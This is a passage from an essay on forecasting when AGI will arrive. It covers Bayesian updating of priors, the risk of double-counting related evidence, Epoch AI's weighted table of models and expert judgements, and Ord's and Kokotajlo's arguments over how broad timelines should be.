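The figure for biological anchors is a linear interpolation between 8% by 2030 and 47% by 2050. Kokotajlo's is the sum of his probabilities for the current American presidential term and the next two, which Forethought gives as 28%, 35% and 13%. The AI Futures Project's range covers only the period before 2028, so its probability by 2036 must be higher. The range also assumes that no government slows AI down.

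Converting a date for the Automated Coder into a date for AGI requires assuming how long the step between them takes. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) shows that in April 2025 Lifland allowed one year between a coding milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. The expert panel's answers imply about 20 years between AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks and AGI. Cotra's milestone is an economic growth rate of 30%, which might come years after AGI if factories and power stations take a long time to build.

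### Updating a prior on visible progress

The priors give low chances for the next decade because they use little beyond the effort spent on building general AI and the failure to build it so far. Davidson leaves out visible progress, which is the evidence trend forecasters start from. A forecaster using his method in 2026 would therefore give the same answer whether AI could do 41% of a set of freelance projects or could barely play draughts.

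The usual way to add that evidence to a prior is to work in odds. The rule is

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if AGI is near ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't).

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance of AGI within ten years, or odds of 1 to 9. She thinks the chance of seeing AI as capable as today's would be 50% if AGI were that near and 10% if it were further away. The evidence is five times as likely in the first case, so her odds rise to 5 to 9, or about 36%.

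| Starting chance | Evidence twice as likely if AGI is near | Five times as likely | Twenty times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 5% | 12% | 35% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |
| 12.5% | 22% | 42% | 74% |

Moving from Davidson's calendar-year forecast to even odds would take evidence that is about 37 times more likely if AGI is near than if it is not. It would be hard to get evidence that strong from benchmark scores alone, but someone who also counts growth in compute starts from a higher prior and needs a smaller factor.

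The factor is a judgement that Davidson says depends on how far today's systems are from AGI, how fast they are improving, how steady that improvement will be, and how sure one is of the answers. In 2021 his answers led him to lower his probability of AGI in the next few years. Most people who follow AI closely would now answer in ways that raise theirs, but by different amounts. The two forecasters in the example with 100 tasks expected the same progress until 2028 but full automation 13 years apart, so progress before 2028 gives neither a reason to move towards the other's view. It should still sway anyone who had expected AI to stall.

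Knowing which problems remain can also lower the forecast. Davidson calculates the effect of applying Laplace's rule to each unsolved problem separately. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one problem remained in 2020, 4% if two did, and 0.8% if three did. Like his other models with several goals, this one treats the problems as independent, so it would still give 0.8% if researchers had already solved 997 problems out of 1,000. A list of three things that AI still can't do is therefore a much weaker reason for doubt than these figures suggest.

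### Counting the same trend twice

The rule for odds is easy to misapply when pieces of evidence are related. Time horizons, coding speedups and revenue all rose largely because the same models got better at programming, so once our forecaster knows about time horizons, she should expect most of the growth in the other two. She might decide that each of the three is five times as likely if AGI is near, and multiply her odds by five three times, which would take her from 10% to 93%. If she multiplies by five for time horizons but only by 1.5 for each of the other two, she ends up at 56%.

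Forecasters can also easily count growth in compute twice. A forecaster with a prior over the effective compute needed for general AI may already have used compute growth to estimate how quickly the field will cover the remaining range. Rising test scores mostly result from that same growth, so she can't use them as a separate reason to expect fast progress. She can still use the level of the scores to judge how much of the range is left.

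Growth in the number of researchers raises a similar problem. Davidson points out that people join a field when it is doing well, so a hiring boom is a sign of progress, but his models don't treat it as one. A forecaster who adds this evidence should give less weight to the successes that attracted the new researchers.

Different pieces of evidence for a forecast can overlap. In its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project gave reasons for earlier dates that included faster growth in time horizons, annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion for Anthropic's coding tool nine months after its release, and the continued confidence of some researchers inside AI companies, who had been using the same coding tools. The project says it doesn't put much weight on these researchers' opinions, but it gives them some because if nobody at the companies believed in an early date, that would be good evidence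 against one.

Agreement between forecasters has the same weakness. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked well-known forecasters and found that everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They had all watched the same few models come out, so their revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to many. The author also admits to feeling that the direction of the next revision is predictable. A forecaster who feels this way should revise her forecast now, because it is inconsistent to keep a forecast while expecting future evidence to push it in one direction.

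### How Epoch AI weighted the models

In 2023 Epoch AI put ten forecasts in one table and asked eight of its staff to weight each by how much they trusted it. They weighted models by how likely they thought the assumptions were to be essentially right, and people or groups by how likely they were to be well calibrated, meaning that things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Average weight |
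|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Models* | | | | | |
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 50% |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 | 28% |
| Jumps in economic growth | 3% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 | 16% |
| Count of insights | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 | 3% |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 3% |
| **Models combined** | **8%** | **27%** | **54%** | **2089** | |
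| *Judgements* | | | | | |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 40% |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 23% |
| Cotra's own view, 2022 | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 17% |
| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 12% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 8% |
| **Judgements combined** | **25%** | **57%** | **88%** | **2045** | |

Three of the models use quite different evidence from the rest. One estimates when the world economy's growth rate will next jump, based on how many times the economy doubled between past jumps. Another starts from a guess at the share of necessary discoveries already made and assumes that the rest will come at a steady pace. Whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular human brain, would be a separate route to general intelligence. Samotsvety is a team of forecasters with strong records in forecasting contests.

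Epoch AI averaged the models' probabilities, because each model rests on assumptions that may be true or false. It took the geometric mean of the odds for the judgement-based forecasts, because each forecaster had already tried to take everything into account. It filled gaps in several forecasts with fitted curves and warned that the ten forecasts don't all predict the same event. Samotsvety's forecast, for instance, was for an AI that could pass a hostile Turing test against a person in the top 5% who has experts to consult.

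The people in the lower half of the table gave much earlier dates for AGI than most of the models. According to Epoch AI, this is because they relied on recent progress in machine learning, which the models with the latest dates leave out. The two halves also overlap, because Cotra's own view is an adjusted version of her biological anchors model. Staff who trusted one tended to trust the other.

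The combined probability depends heavily on who sets the weights. One employee gave biological anchors a weight of 83%, while another, weighting the same five models, gave them 14%. Applied to the probabilities in the table, the first employee's weights give a 41% chance by 2050 and the second's give 16%.

The table is also out of date, which affects the early years most. Accounting for the growth in effective compute since 2020 moves the median of Cotra's difficulty distribution from 2052 to about 2031. At half the weight, the updated distribution alone contributes 25 percentage points by 2031, about three times Epoch AI's combined chance for 2030.

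The weights should change as evidence comes in, as Davidson's did when he combined his own forecasts. He shows that keeping them fixed would make the forecasts for single years inconsistent with the forecast for several years together.

Updating the weights can change AGI forecasts a lot. In one test, Davidson gave equal weight to a calendar-year forecast and an optimistic compute-based forecast. With fixed weights, the combined chance of AGI by 2036 was 13%. When he updated the weights to reflect that AGI had not been built by 2020, the compute-based forecast's weight fell to 23% and the combined chance fell to 8.3%. By the same logic, models that predicted slow growth in AI's abilities should now get less weight, because forecasters can check that prediction before AGI arrives.

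### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord's essay for Forethought argues that most people should spread their probability widely instead of choosing between short and long timelines. One of his reasons is that well-informed people disagree. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AI comparable to a country full of geniuses by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. To justify a narrow range, a forecaster must believe that nearly everyone outside it is wrong, and Ord thinks nobody is in a good position to judge all their arguments and evidence.

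He also points out that the experts' own ranges are wide. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for very early dates, has an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050, with a most likely year of 2028 and a median of 2030. Ord's own interval is wider still, from three to a hundred years, with a median of 2038. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving in the next five years at about one in five.

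In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each drew a distribution for the year when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the distributions overlapped a great deal, and all three rose to an early peak and then declined slowly. Ord thinks averaging the three is a reasonable way to forecast. By early 2026 Kokotajlo's dates had moved later and Erdil's earlier, which brought the two somewhat closer together.

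The history of individual forecasts also supports him, because someone whose best guess moves by decades in a few years shouldn't claim to know the date to within five years. According to the AI Futures Project, in 2021 Lifland's median for AGI was 2060. In April 2025 it was 2031, and in January 2026 it was 2035. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018. It moved to 2030 by the end of 2020, then to 2027, and by January 2026 it was December 2030.

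Ord's argument from disagreement works best when everyone has answered the same question, as the three forecasters did in 2023. Amodei and Erdil, however, gave dates for different achievements. If a forecaster averages those dates, some of the spread in her distribution will come from the difference in definitions, and it would disappear if she settled on one definition first.

### The case for earlier and narrower dates

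Other forecasters think the evidence from 2026 is strong enough to justify a narrower range. Their clearest forecasts are for the full automation of AI research and development. In April, Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised his probability of this happening by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, though he called his guesses unstable. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put it above 60% in *Automating AI Research* (2026), and says he came to this view reluctantly from public information. By July Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2028, as he told Rodriguez and Cox (2026). In November the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again because of METR's report on Anthropic.

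While effective compute grows this fast, forecasters can give a narrow range of dates without knowing precisely how hard AGI is to build. Growth will be slower in later years. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project expects that its forecasts will probably narrow if new evidence makes AGI seem nearer, but may widen if it makes AGI seem further away.

Kokotajlo also argues that pessimists about deep learning have a poor record. They have often named a barrier that would stop it, and he says each one was overcome within a couple of years. He thinks the best remaining candidate is that AI needs far more data than people do to learn the same thing, but that this matters less for AI research, where companies can generate huge amounts of data.

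This record is a good reason to doubt any particular prediction of a wall. It is weaker evidence that no wall remains, because the hardest parts of AGI may be ones that nobody has tested AI on yet. The evidence from 2026 raises the chance of an early date much more than it lowers the chance of a very late one. A forecaster can accept both arguments. Suppose she gives 70% to the view that AGI will arrive by 2031 and 30% to Ord's distribution. Her median is before 2031. But if she treats Ord's milestone as AGI, at least 15% of her probability lies after 2038, so her 80% interval extends past that year.

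### Shape, growth and milestone

Disagreements about the *shape* of the difficulty distribution concern how much work is left and how much of it is in the tail. They explain most of the difference among the AI Futures Project's three forecasters, who nearly agreed in August on the earliest plausible date for an Automated Coder but not on the latest. Doubts about how much of the distance to AGI is measured by benchmarks are also about shape, and benchmark results can't settle them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes such doubts as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, which Erdil co-founded.

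Disagreements about *growth* are easier to resolve, since Epoch AI and others measure compute, spending and algorithms every year. Davidson's probability of general AI by 2036 is 4% using calendar years and 15% using compute, and faster growth accounts for much of that gap. It also accounts for part of the change from Cotra's 2052 to the dates people now get from her framework. It is harder to predict how much AI will speed up its own development. When the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model in December 2025, its date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, largely because the new model used smaller speedups before that point. METR's estimate from Anthropic is directly relevant to the size of these speedups, but nobody yet has a comparable measurement of the tail.

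The choice of *milestone* can matter as much as either. It accounts for a gap of about three years between the forecasts on Metaculus's two questions, while in the AI Impacts survey the answers about "every task" and "every occupation" were 69 years apart. It may also explain some of the eight-year gap between Kokotajlo's January median and Ord's. Ord is forecasting AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is already doubling the pace of science and technology. AI could match top experts well before that if there were too few chips to run many copies of it, or if experiments in other sciences remained slow.

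FutureSearch tried to remove this source of disagreement by using one definition for all forecasters, under which AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Its author concedes that the definition is a stretch for some forecasters. The medians on its chart still run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so a shared definition would narrow the disagreement but leave much of it.
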